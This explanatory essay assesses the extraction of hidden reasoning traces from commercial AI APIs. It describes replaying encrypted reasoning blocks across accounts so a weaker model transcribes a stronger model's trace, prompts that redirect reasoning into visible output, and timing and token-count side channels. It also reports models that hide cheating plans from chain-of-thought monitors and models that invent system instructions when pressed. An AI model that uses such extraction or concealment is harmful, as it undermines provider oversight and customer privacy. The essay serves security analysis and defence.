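# Is the extraction of hidden reasoning traces a meaningful security risk for AI providers?

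## What providers hide and what it means to extract it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to the best-known reasoning models, hide the trace from customers and show them either a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, or nothing at all. They do this partly to keep rivals from training on it. In 2026 researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden traces, or something close to them, through ordinary paid access, and providers reported organised attempts to do the same. It is still unclear how much this matters.

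### Trace, summary and answer

*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, includes a small example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The summary and answer below follow the guide in substance. The trace is invented, since Anthropic releases none, but it resembles a real one, with an attempt, some checking, and then a second method.

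| Text | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning trace (invented) | Digits of 1071 add to 9, digits of 462 add to 12, so 3 divides both. Leaves 357 and 154. 154 is 2 × 7 × 11. Does 7 go into 357? 7 × 51, yes. 51 and 22 share nothing. So 3 × 7 = 21. Try Euclid to be safe: 1071 less 924 is 147, 462 less 441 is 21, and 147 is 7 × 21. Good, 21. |
| Reasoning summary | Euclidean algorithm. Remainders 147, 21, 0. Result 21. |
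| Final answer | The greatest common divisor is 21, by the Euclidean algorithm (divide, take the remainder, repeat). |

The summary includes the tidy method but omits the factoring that came first. Real traces can be much rougher than this one. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered hidden traces from all three providers' models. In a blog post about the paper with the same title, the programmer Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is working on a web page's styling: "Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css."

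Traces also tend to be long. Providers count text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking* contains 297 tokens of thought and 171 tokens of output. According to OpenAI, the hidden part can reach tens of thousands of tokens on harder problems. Customers pay for all of these tokens, and the provider reports the count, so an outsider can know the length of a trace without seeing it.

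A reasoning trace is text the model wrote, not a transcript of its internal computation. Anthropic has pointed out that nothing guarantees this text describes the process that produced the answer. The trace may still be very useful to whoever extracts it.

### How hiding became normal

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the model's release in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) displayed a few of its chains of thought as showpieces, but users of the product saw only a model-generated summary.

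Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, instead showed its thinking in raw form. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gave three reasons: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between what a model thinks and what it tells people, and the traces were interesting to read. The company called the feature a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models, which it did within months. Anthropic told developers that Claude 4 models returned summaries, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned the full text.

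Google's change came in between and drew the most complaints. Google had already removed raw thoughts from its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls a model, but had left them visible in AI Studio, its website for developers. In May 2025 it replaced them with summaries there too. Developers objected in a forum thread, *Massive Regression*, that they needed the full text to debug their prompts. Logan Kilpatrick, the Google product manager whom VentureBeat quoted on the change, replied in the thread that very few people who use the Gemini app read the thoughts. He also conceded the developers' point and said he could imagine raw thoughts becoming a "critical requirement" of all AI systems as models do more in their reasoning steps.

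As of late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still don't return the raw reasoning trace. Google returns only the final output unless a developer turns summaries on. OpenAI also makes summaries optional, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before receiving them. Anthropic's newer models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, and warns that several models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. All three providers can also return an encrypted reasoning block, a form of the trace that the customer's software can't read but sends back with later requests so that the model can continue its reasoning.

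OpenAI's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are an exception among the three companies' products. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on these models' full traces, which its hosted models do not provide. Researchers can use models of this kind to compare a recovered trace with the original.

### The reasons providers give

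OpenAI's o1 announcement contains most of the case for hiding reasoning traces. The company wanted to be able to read the trace for signs of trouble, such as the model manipulating its user. That only works if the model writes freely, so OpenAI would not train the trace to follow its content policies or to please anyone. A trace without that training may contain things a company does not want to show customers, so OpenAI hid it. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

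Later research supports the first step of that argument. OpenAI found that its models' traces often contain explicit plans to cheat on a task, and that strong supervision of the traces can teach the models to conceal those plans while still cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and outputs. These findings are a reason to keep traces out of training. They are a reason to hide traces from users only if publication would push a company to clean up the text, which is plausible but is a separate claim. Hiding traces from users also has not been enough to keep them out of training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let the systems that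 score a model during training see its traces.

When Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking visible, it worried about misuse and did not list competition among the drawbacks. It warned that readers might find the traces detached or half-baked, because the thinking had not received the training that shapes the model's personality. It also thought that malicious users might study the traces to find better jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and, more speculatively, that models might start to hide some of their thoughts if they learned that those thoughts were on display. Even then, Anthropic encrypted the rare passages on subjects such as dangerous weapons. Its current documentation gives the purpose of summaries as "preventing misuse", which could include copying by rivals.

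Providers have since become more explicit about the commercial reason. OpenAI now discards an encrypted block if a customer moves it to another organisation or to a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls unauthorised distillation of Gemini a form of intellectual property theft and identifies the model's reasoning as a common target.

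### What a rival would do with a trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covert distillation, which often breaks the provider's terms of use. An authorised team may be able to train on the teacher's internal activations or probabilities, but an outsider has only the text it returns, so the amount of text and how much of the reasoning it contains matter a great deal.

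Take the greatest common divisor again. Training gives the student the question *q* and adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's text becomes a more probable continuation. Suppose the rival holds only the bare answer *a*. Then training raises *p(a | q)*, the probability of "21" given the question, and the student has to learn to leap from two numbers to a third. Suppose instead that the rival also holds the trace *t*. Training now raises

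*p(t, a | q) = p(t | q) × p(a | q, t)*.

The last factor is easy to raise, because the trace already ends in 21. Nearly all the learning goes into raising *p(t | q)*, the probability of writing out the digit sums, the divisions and the second check. After training on many thousands of problems, the student should produce similar working for numbers that were not in those problems.

In practice the contrast is less stark, since a visible answer usually explains some of its working. A trace should therefore be compared with everything a customer already sees. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with open-weight models in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*. Their student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it on questions and answers alone, on questions with summaries, on questions with recovered traces of two kinds, and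 on questions with the teacher's original traces. All the copies then took the same mathematics and programming tests, and the gaps between their scores measure how much the extra text helped.

Traces are attractive to a rival because another company has already done the hard part. OpenAI taught o1 to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, most of them failures, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A trace records an approach that training reinforced, and a student model can imitate it without repeating the search.

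### Three kinds of extraction

Several quite different things go by the name of extraction, and they differ in what they could recover even if they worked perfectly.

*Transcription* makes a model repeat an existing hidden trace in visible text. Panfilov and colleagues did this by giving a strong model's encrypted block to a weaker model from the same provider, which could read the block and had fewer defences against copying it out. At best, transcription yields the original word for word, including abandoned attempts and any private information the model had picked up. It can also recover traces from other people's conversations if their encrypted blocks have become public. But a model asked to copy may paraphrase, skip or make things up, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the company can compare the copy with the original.

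In *reconstruction*, another model uses the question, the visible answer and any summary to write reasoning that would connect them, without access to the hidden trace. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, trace inversion, which uses a model specially trained for the job. At best, reconstruction produces a sound argument that leads to the same answer. This argument may resemble the original where a problem has one natural solution. But in the example above, a reconstruction from the summary would very likely give Euclid's algorithm and miss the factoring, because the visible text contains no sign of it. For the same reason, reconstruction cannot be relied on to reveal a secret that appeared only in the trace.

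*Redirection* gets the model to reason in a part of the output that the user can see. Unlike reconstruction, it yields the teacher's own reasoning, but that reasoning is newly generated under an unusual request. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish between the trace a model writes when asked normally, the hidden trace it writes under the altered request, and the reasoning it displays. The displayed reasoning can closely match the hidden trace from the same request while both differ from how the model would ordinarily have reasoned. At best, redirection gives a rival real reasoning on any problem the rival chooses, but it cannot recover the trace from a past conversation.

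### What would make the risk meaningful

Even when an extraction succeeds spectacularly, the risk to the provider depends mostly on the answers to four other questions.

Recovered text can be faithful to the hidden reasoning in length, wording or content, and it can match in one of these without matching in the others. For example, invented text may have exactly the right number of tokens. How faithful the text needs to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. A stolen password is useless if one character is wrong, but a student model may learn well from reasoning that its teacher never wrote.

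The value of a hidden trace depends on how much it adds to the visible outputs. A customer already has the answer and often a summary, and can use another model to fill in the steps. If a student model trained on that material does as well as one trained on the original traces, hiding the traces protects little and extracting them gains little. If training on the originals works much better, the provider is protecting something valuable, and it matters which kind of extraction gets closest to them.

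Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation puts model developers and service providers at risk, but typically not average users. The Frontier Model Forum is more worried about the public, since a student model can acquire a teacher's abilities in, say, hacking without the teacher's safety training. Transcription can also harm, more directly, developers who post session logs online without knowing what is inside the encrypted blocks.

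A provider can close the route Panfilov and colleagues took by making encrypted blocks useless outside the conversation they came from. That would not stop reconstruction, which needs only text the customer has legitimately received, or redirection, which depends on how the model responds to a request. A fix can therefore fully block one kind of extraction and still leave the value of the hidden trace exposed to another.

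## Why hidden reasoning can leak by design

There are three arguments for expecting hidden reasoning to leak. The first is based on where the trace is stored, the second on the fact that the model has to read it, and the third on what the visible answer reveals. They support different conclusions, and only the storage argument describes a mistake that a provider can correct.

### Storage: the customer carries the trace

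Many customers use a model's API statelessly, meaning the provider's server keeps nothing between requests and each request must contain the whole conversation so far. This complicates tool use for reasoning models. Google's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a customer who asks a model to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model reasons about the task, issues a tool call for the customer's software to look up the flight, and stops. The flight's status arrives in a new request, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so someone must have stored that reasoning.

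The provider can store the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a mode in which OpenAI's server keeps the reasoning and the customer sends back only an identifier. But some customers have compliance rules that forbid this. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. For these customers, OpenAI relies on encrypted reasoning blocks, which it decrypts in memory when the customer returns them and discards after use. Anthropic has also linked its encrypted blocks to the stateless design of its API. Google goes further and requires customers to return the block when a Gemini 3 model calls a tool.

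A provider could avoid the problem by throwing the reasoning away, but the model would then do slightly worse. OpenAI found that its model improved by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, when it got its earlier reasoning back.

As of July 2026 no provider had published the details of its encryption. The blocks behave like the output of *authenticated encryption*, a standard technique that both hides a text and detects changes to it. The encryption function takes a secret key *K*, a number *N* that the sender uses only once, the trace *t*, and some *associated data* *A*, which the function protects against alteration without hiding it. It returns a ciphertext *c* and a short tag *g*:

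*(c, g) = Enc(K, N, A, t)*.

Decryption returns *t* only if the ciphertext, the tag, *N* and *A* all belong together, and otherwise returns an error. Someone without the key can learn only the trace's approximate length from the ciphertext, and can't alter a block or forge a new one that the server will accept.

Neither guarantee restricts where a genuine block can be used. If a customer changes one character of the encrypted block for the trace about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the server rejects it. If the customer instead puts the unchanged block into a conversation about holiday plans, the tag is still correct, so the server decrypts it and the model receives the earlier reasoning about digit sums. This reuse is called replay. A provider can prevent it by including the account, the conversation and the model in *A*, and having the server recompute *A* from each request.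 A block from a different account, conversation or model then fails to decrypt. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that the providers had not done this, and that their blocks authenticated the content of the reasoning but not its context.

### How replay became extraction

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across the blocks in May 2026, when an AI agent he was setting up produced an error message about a signature in Claude's thinking. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes his weekend of experiments on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Any change to a block caused an error, but the servers accepted an unchanged block out of order, in a different session, and even from a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive. Green inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.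 If so, the protection of everyone's reasoning would depend on the same, rarely changed key, which would be a concern for customers who had chosen zero data retention.

A server may accept a block without the model using it, so Green also looked for signs that the model had read the replayed text. Usually there were none. In one case, though, a session's reasoning involved a social security number. When Green replayed its block in a new session on another account, GPT-5.5 produced the same number without being asked, so the replayed reasoning had clearly reached the model.

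This fell short of stealing a secret. Green tried to get a model to think about sensitive data in one session and reveal it in another, but if he had told the model not to output the data, it mostly obeyed, even after he moved the encrypted block. He suspected that some wording would get around this but never found it. He said he had shown only that text he could make a model say openly might also end up in an encrypted block.

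Green reported his results to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Green sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in replay, but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the dismissal to providers in general, whereas Green attributes it only to Anthropic. He thought Anthropic's decision was mostly fine, and it was defensible on the evidence he had, because he could replay the blocks but not read them. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before somebody found a use for them.

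Panfilov and colleagues had found one by July. They replayed blocks across sessions and users, and also tested which models could read other models' blocks. For each provider, they took six models and tried each model's blocks in all six, including the model that had produced them. The table counts the pairings in which the receiving model responded to the reasoning.

| Provider | Pairings that worked | Exceptions |
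| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 31 of 36 | No other model could read Claude Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | 21 of 36 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini could each read only their own blocks |
| Google | 36 of 36 | None |

OpenAI's lower count makes it look better protected than it was. An attacker needs only one weak model that can read the blocks, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, could read blocks from the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol and from all the older GPT models in the test. The failures came from sending blocks to older models, which an attacker did not need to do. Claude Fable 5 was a real exception, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the weak model that transcribed the reasoning of Anthropic's other models, could not use Fable 5's blocks. Anthropic evidently could restrict a block to one model when it wanted to.

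Portability had legitimate uses. A customer might switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task, return to an earlier point and branch off, or shorten a long history. A provider might also redirect a request to another model. A block that works only in the conversation that produced it interferes with all of these uses, and Panfilov and colleagues think that most providers chose the more permissive design. The providers' own servers decrypted the blocks, so nobody needed to break the cipher. A model then copied out the text, and the copy nearly always had the right length, both in these tests and in those of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

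The storage argument therefore explains the 2026 leak well, but it doesn't show that such leaks are inevitable. A stateless API needs blocks that travel to the customer and back, but those blocks don't have to work for unrelated customers. The attack stopped working at all three providers after Panfilov and colleagues disclosed it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes newer models whose blocks work only after the same preceding conversation and, in most cases, only in the same or a linked account.

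### Access: the model has to read it

Even if a provider fixes all of this, so that a block works only for the right customer, in the right conversation, with the right model, the model still has to read the block. Anthropic explains that its server decrypts the block to reconstruct the original thinking when it assembles the prompt. The trace is then plain text in the model's input, alongside whatever the customer has just written, and repeating text from its input is among the easiest things a language model can do.

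Let *m* be the visible conversation and *y* the model's next output. The model draws *y* from a distribution

*p(y | m, t)*,

in which the key *K* appears nowhere. The trace *t* has to be there, since earlier reasoning that had no effect on the output would be pointless. To keep the trace secret, the provider also needs the probability that *y* repeats *t* to be tiny for every message *m* that a customer might think of sending. Encryption does nothing to bring that about. The provider has to rely on training the model to refuse, and on filters around the model.

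A language model reads its hidden reasoning unencrypted, in the same stream of text as instructions from the user, who is not supposed to see that reasoning. A password manager also handles passwords unencrypted, but it runs fixed code, whereas a language model's user can try to talk it into revealing the secret. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason, and advise users never to treat an encrypted block as confidential storage. Anthropic has acknowledged that customers could get Claude to print its reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation.

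How much this matters depends on how reliably models refuse. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once per trace. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is *1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. This overstates the attacker's chances, because real attempts are not independent and a provider may notice the strange requests and close the account. Even so, a refusal rate that would be excellent for most purposes can be too low to reliably keep a trace secret.

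The experiments suggest that models vary widely in how readily they refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied out reasoning in response to one fixed request, which Panfilov and colleagues used for all the Claude models in their main test. GPT-5.6 Luna took much more effort, as the researchers had to vary the wording from block to block, sample repeatedly, and get around additional safeguards. They believe that a direct attack on a frontier model is also possible, but the attacker would face stronger refusals as well as filters on the input and output. Green's failures in May are consistent with this. Refusal is a real defence, but portable blocks reduced a strong model's protection to that of the weakest model able to read its reasoning.

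Because the provider has both the trace and the answer, it can filter for passages that appear in both. This should catch exact copying fairly well, but it will be less effective against a paraphrase, which a rival may find almost as useful for training.

Providers could delete each reasoning trace once the model has finished its turn, an option Panfilov and colleagues consider. Some models have worked roughly this way. OpenAI discarded the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini after each turn, and Anthropic still drops the reasoning of finished turns for its older models. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, which leaves much more text that a user can ask about in a later request.

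Deleting reasoning traces would stop people from transcribing them from old conversations, including other people's. It would not protect a trace during the turn that produces it, because the model needs the trace in its context to write the answer. Deletion would only modestly inconvenience someone who wants to train a rival model, since they can ask new questions and try to obtain the reasoning in the same turn.

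Storing traces on the provider's server has the same limitation. It would stop customers from moving blocks around and let the provider control which model reads a trace, and in whose conversation, but it can't prevent that model from revealing the trace. Panfilov and colleagues write that server-side storage would preclude both replay and extraction attacks. Their claim about extraction is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own observation that any model continuing a conversation must process its earlier reasoning.

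The access argument is thus harder to rebut than the storage argument, but it establishes less. It shows that encryption alone cannot guarantee secrecy, but not that an attacker can extract traces from a particular model in large numbers or at a worthwhile price.

### Inference: the answer narrows down the reasoning

An outsider with no encrypted block, facing a model that never repeats its reasoning, still has the question *q* and the visible answer *a*. By Bayes' rule, these say something about the trace:

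*p(t | q, a) ∝ p(t | q) × p(a | q, t)*.

The first factor on the right covers the traces a model might plausibly write for this question, and the second gives more weight to those that would lead to the answer it gave. A full proof or a working program narrows down the possible traces a great deal, while a bare "yes" barely does. An answer reveals nothing about the reasoning only if it didn't depend on it, and customers wouldn't pay extra for reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

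However, many possible traces are usually consistent with the answer. An outsider can reconstruct one of them, but can't tell from the visible text whether it is the one the model wrote. The outsider also doesn't know the first factor, which describes the traces the model tends to write, because those traces are hidden. The outsider has to rely on the tendencies of a different model instead.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes a worked example that shows both effects. The question gives two vectors, *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (−3, 2), and asks for the number *k* that makes *ka* + *b* parallel to *a* − 3*b*. The visible answer from GPT-5.4 mini contains the whole derivation. The vectors are (*k* − 3, 2*k* + 2) and (10, −4), their components must be proportional, and so *k* = −1/3. Any sound trace has to contain something like this, and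 the reconstruction sets out to solve the problem in the same way. But it also includes a "wait", a passage about whether the vectors point in the same or opposite directions, and a check for further solutions. Nothing in the visible text indicates that GPT-5.4 mini's own trace contained these hesitations. The reconstructing model was trained on another model's traces, in which they are common.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to produce traces that were consistent with the visible text and good for training, not to recover the original. They could still measure how closely their traces matched the originals on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. On a 0-to-100 scale of token overlap, their reconstructions scored 53 with a summary and 49 without one. A model with no special training for the task scored 35 with a summary and 38 without, so a fair amount of the overlap comes from writing about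 the same problem. On a stricter measure, based on the longest sequence of tokens occurring in the same order in both texts, the reconstructions scored only 25 and 22.

These figures fit the argument well because the reconstructions contain much of the original's material but considerably less of its order. They may also overstate how well the method works. The reconstructing model was trained on traces from a small model that DeepSeek had itself distilled from R1, so it could have learned some of R1's patterns. An outsider would have less information to work from if the target model had no distilled version available.

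Hidden reasoning cannot be inferred from an answer that does not depend on what the model thought about. Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work privately through an obscure topic in chemistry and then reply only that it was ready. That reply is equally likely for every topic, so the second factor in Bayes' rule does not favor any of them. The transcribed trace nevertheless included the topic's name and detailed reasoning about it.

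A summary can also mislead an outsider who tries to reconstruct the reasoning. On a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.8's summary describes a methodical analysis of triangles. In the trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, the model begins by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before doing any geometry. A reconstruction from the summary would presumably have included only the geometry.

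It is debatable whether inferring a model's reasoning from its answer should count as a leak. Textbook readers can often work out how the author solved a problem, and textbooks are meant to make that possible. A provider could reveal less by giving shorter, less helpful answers. Otherwise, hiding a trace mainly protects what readers can't infer from the answer, such as false starts, private details and the model's own way of working.

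Customers can see the token count and response time, which depend on the hidden trace just as the answer does. Green gave a model a secret, told it never to reveal the secret, and made the amount of hidden reasoning depend on one bit of it at a time. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit of a single byte, long and short reasoning corresponded to ones and zeros. Response times carried a very similar signal, so an attacker might not need the encrypted block. No change to the encryption would fix this, though the method is slow and Green called the test absurd.

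He then tried to extract the instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their own models. As far as he could tell, the models have no such instructions when customers use them through the API, but they readily answered that they did and made up plausible ones when he pressed them.

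## Tests on open models, where recovered and original traces can be compared

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can check a trace recovered from their models against the hidden one, but the check is easy with an open model. A researcher gives the attack only what a paying customer would see, then compares the recovered trace with the model's real one. Four research groups did this in 2026. Their recovered traces range from copies with a few changed symbols to texts about as similar to the original as a second attempt at the same problem would be.

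### Measuring a match

Let *t* be the original trace, *r* the recovered one, and *len* the number of tokens in each. The simplest measure is the length error:

*length error = | len(r) / len(t) − 1 |*.

An attacker can calculate the length error for a closed model too, because the provider reports the token count. But any text of the right length has an error of zero, whatever it contains. The error also can't exceed 100% for a text that is too short, while it has no upper limit for one that is too long.

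Token-overlap F1 compares the words. If *s* is the number of tokens the two texts share, counting repeats, then *s / len(r)* is the share of the recovered text that also occurs in the original, and *s / len(t)* is the share of the original that also occurs in the recovered text. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which simplifies to

*F1 = 2s / (len(r) + len(t))*.

F1 ignores word order completely. ROUGE-L takes order into account by replacing *s* with *L*, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

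*ROUGE-L = 2L / (len(r) + len(t))*.

Exact token match lines up the two texts and finds the stretches that agree token for token. It then divides the number of original tokens in those stretches, *m*, by the length of the original:

*exact match = m / len(t)*.

In this hypothetical example, the original trace is "so 3 divides both which leaves 357 and 154", and each of its nine words counts as one token. The table shows scores for three possible recoveries. The last three measures run from 0 to 100.

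| Recovered text | Length error | F1 | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed: "which leaves 357 and 154 so 3 divides both" | 0% | 100 | 56 | 56 |
| Paraphrased: "three goes into each number leaving 357 and 154" | 0% | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Padded: the original, then "hmm wait maybe try another prime such as five" | 100% | 67 | 67 | 100 |

The reversed text scores better than the paraphrase on every measure of wording, even though it gets the argument backwards and the paraphrase makes the same step as the original. The padded text has a perfect exact-match score although half of it is invented, so exact match is informative only when considered together with length.

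With real traces, two texts of several thousand tokens about the same problem will share a lot of numbers, symbols and common words, so F1 can be fairly high even if one writer never saw the other's work.

### Copying a trace the model still holds

The closest copies come from *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). During a tool call, while the model's reasoning is still in context, the attack gets the model to write out the trace where the customer can read it. Panfilov and colleagues also use transcription, but in *EchoCoT* the model copies its own trace and no encrypted block is transferred.

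Qu and colleagues tested three Chinese models whose traces they could record: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2. They used software to refine the attack's wording on 540 questions, then used the final wording, unchanged, on 360 new ones in mathematics, programming, science and commonsense reasoning. A recovered trace met their 90% criterion if its length was within 10% of the original's and its exact-match score was at least 90. The 99% criterion required a length within 1% and a score of at least 99. The table gives results for the best version of the attack.

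| Model | Average length error | F1 | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Met 90% criterion | Met 99% criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52% | 83 | 82 | 82 | 66.4% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 104% | 69 | 66 | 65 | 41.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 64% | 59 | 52 | 50 | 30.8% | 22.8% |

Around 70% or more of the traces that met the 90% criterion also met the 99% one. So the attack tends either to produce an almost perfect copy or to fail badly, and few individual traces are close to the average. This also explains why average length errors can be large even when success rates are high. GLM's average length error was 104%, so some of its outputs must have been more than twice as long as the original.

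The best copies are nearly exact. On one physics question, DeepSeek produced a trace of 21,106 tokens, and the attack's copy had 21,109. Three of the 1,132 lines differed, and only in their notation for mathematical symbols.

The attack also worked on questions that were not used to refine it. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 80% of DeepSeek's traces met the 90% criterion. The share was 71% on JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and 64% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Across these sets, it was 40% to 50% for GLM and 12% to 37% for Qwen. Each set had only 100 questions, so sampling error alone could move these figures by up to about ten points.

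Longer traces were harder to copy. For DeepSeek, the success rate at the 90% level was 59% to 86% for traces of up to 16,000 tokens, depending on length, but 32% for longer ones. This limits the attack somewhat, since the hardest problems tend to produce the longest traces, which a rival may want most.

A control experiment by Qu and colleagues is fairly decisive evidence that the models were copying the trace, not solving the problem again in a similar way. When they removed the trace from the model's context before the extraction request, success at the 90% level fell from 66% for DeepSeek, 24% for Qwen and 48% for GLM to zero for all three. The models could still explain how to solve the problem, but they could no longer reproduce the text.

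However, the trace that the attack copies is not quite the one an ordinary customer's question would have produced. Before it begins to reason, the model has already been told to record its reasoning with a tool, which may affect what it writes. Qu and colleagues found that the final answer under this request agreed with the answer to the plain question in 84.2% to 93.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the attack. They take this as evidence that the core reasoning survived.

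This is rather weak evidence, because a model can reach the same answer through different reasoning, especially when the answer is correct. The paper also doesn't report how often two ordinary runs would agree. A difference in reasoning hardly matters to someone collecting training data, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the model normally reasons.

### When the request changes the reasoning

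Lu and colleagues measured the effect of the request directly. Their method, Reasoning Exposure Prompting, is a form of redirection. It shows the model a few solved examples that include the reasoning, and the model tends to answer the next question the same way. For 500 questions, they compared the displayed reasoning with the hidden trace from the same request and with the trace the model writes when asked normally. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

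| Model | Displayed and hidden, same request | Displayed and ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 9 |

Qwen3.6-27B's displayed reasoning matches the hidden trace from the same request as closely as Qwen3-14B's does, but it is half as similar to the model's ordinary reasoning. A study that measured only the match to the hidden trace would rate the two models as equally exposed. In a separate test on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scores were even further apart, at up to 87 for the same request and about 32 for ordinary reasoning.

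The altered request only partly explains this gap. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning after solving the problem, without giving it any examples, its hidden trace had a ROUGE-L score of 40 against its ordinary trace. With examples, the score was 34. A model's reasoning evidently varies a good deal between runs anyway, and the examples changed it only slightly more.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues casts doubt on the higher scores. They ran each question several times under the altered request and compared the displayed reasoning with the hidden traces from its own run and the other runs. If the model were copying, the displayed reasoning should match the trace from its own run far better than the others. For Qwen3-14B, ROUGE-L was 20 for the same run and 18 for other runs, and the displayed reasoning was closest to its own hidden trace only about a third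 of the time. In this experiment, at least, the model seems mostly to have worked through the problem again.

A score of 20 is also hard to reconcile with the 62 in the table, and in another experiment in the same paper the figure for this model is 73. Fidelity clearly depends a lot on the setup, so the contrast between the two columns deserves more weight than any single number.

ROUGE-L penalises paraphrase, so Lu and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini break traces into individual reasoning steps and match steps with the same meaning. By this measure, Qwen3-14B's displayed reasoning scored 98 against the hidden trace and 94 against the ordinary one. The output from a plain request to repeat the reasoning scored 91 against the ordinary trace. These scores may overstate fidelity, because almost any competent explanation will score high on a measure of meaning if most routes to a solution involve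 the same steps.

Qu and colleagues ran Reasoning Exposure Prompting on their three models as a comparison. Its exact-match scores against the hidden trace from the same request averaged between 17 and 20, and at most 1.9% of the recovered traces met the 90% criterion. The method therefore rarely yields a copy, but it is meant to produce reasoning that is useful for training, which these scores don't measure.

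The two papers report very different rates of agreement between final answers. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's answer matched in only 34% of cases under the altered request and 39% under the plain one, which suggests that the examples didn't cause most of the mismatches. When Qu and colleagues applied the method to their own models, the answers agreed in 88% to 93% of cases. Qu and colleagues had a language model judge whether two answers reached the same conclusion, and a stricter comparison by Lu and colleagues may explain part of the difference.

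### How much two ordinary traces differ

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar a model's ordinary traces are when it answers the same question twice. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 80 competition mathematics problems, with ten runs per problem, and then compared ordinary traces with reasoning obtained by redirection. The table uses two further measures. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words in any order, so it is close to F1. The last column gives the percentage of the two texts' distinct five-word phrases that appear in both.

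| Model | Traces compared | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Shared five-word phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two ordinary traces | 61 | 20 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ordinary and redirected | 54 | 19 | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Two ordinary traces | 59 | 20 | 1.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary and redirected | 47 | 17 | 0.8% |

Two ordinary traces for the same question thus share about 60% of their words but very little of their phrasing. This makes the best EchoCoT results more convincing. Both studies used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though on different questions, and a model whose own traces usually score 20 against each other will not reach an exact match of 99 over thousands of tokens by chance.

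It also changes how to read the ordinary-reasoning column in Lu and colleagues' results. The ROUGE-L of 32 is low on a scale up to 100, but a second ordinary trace might not have scored much higher. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues used other models and a broader mix of questions.

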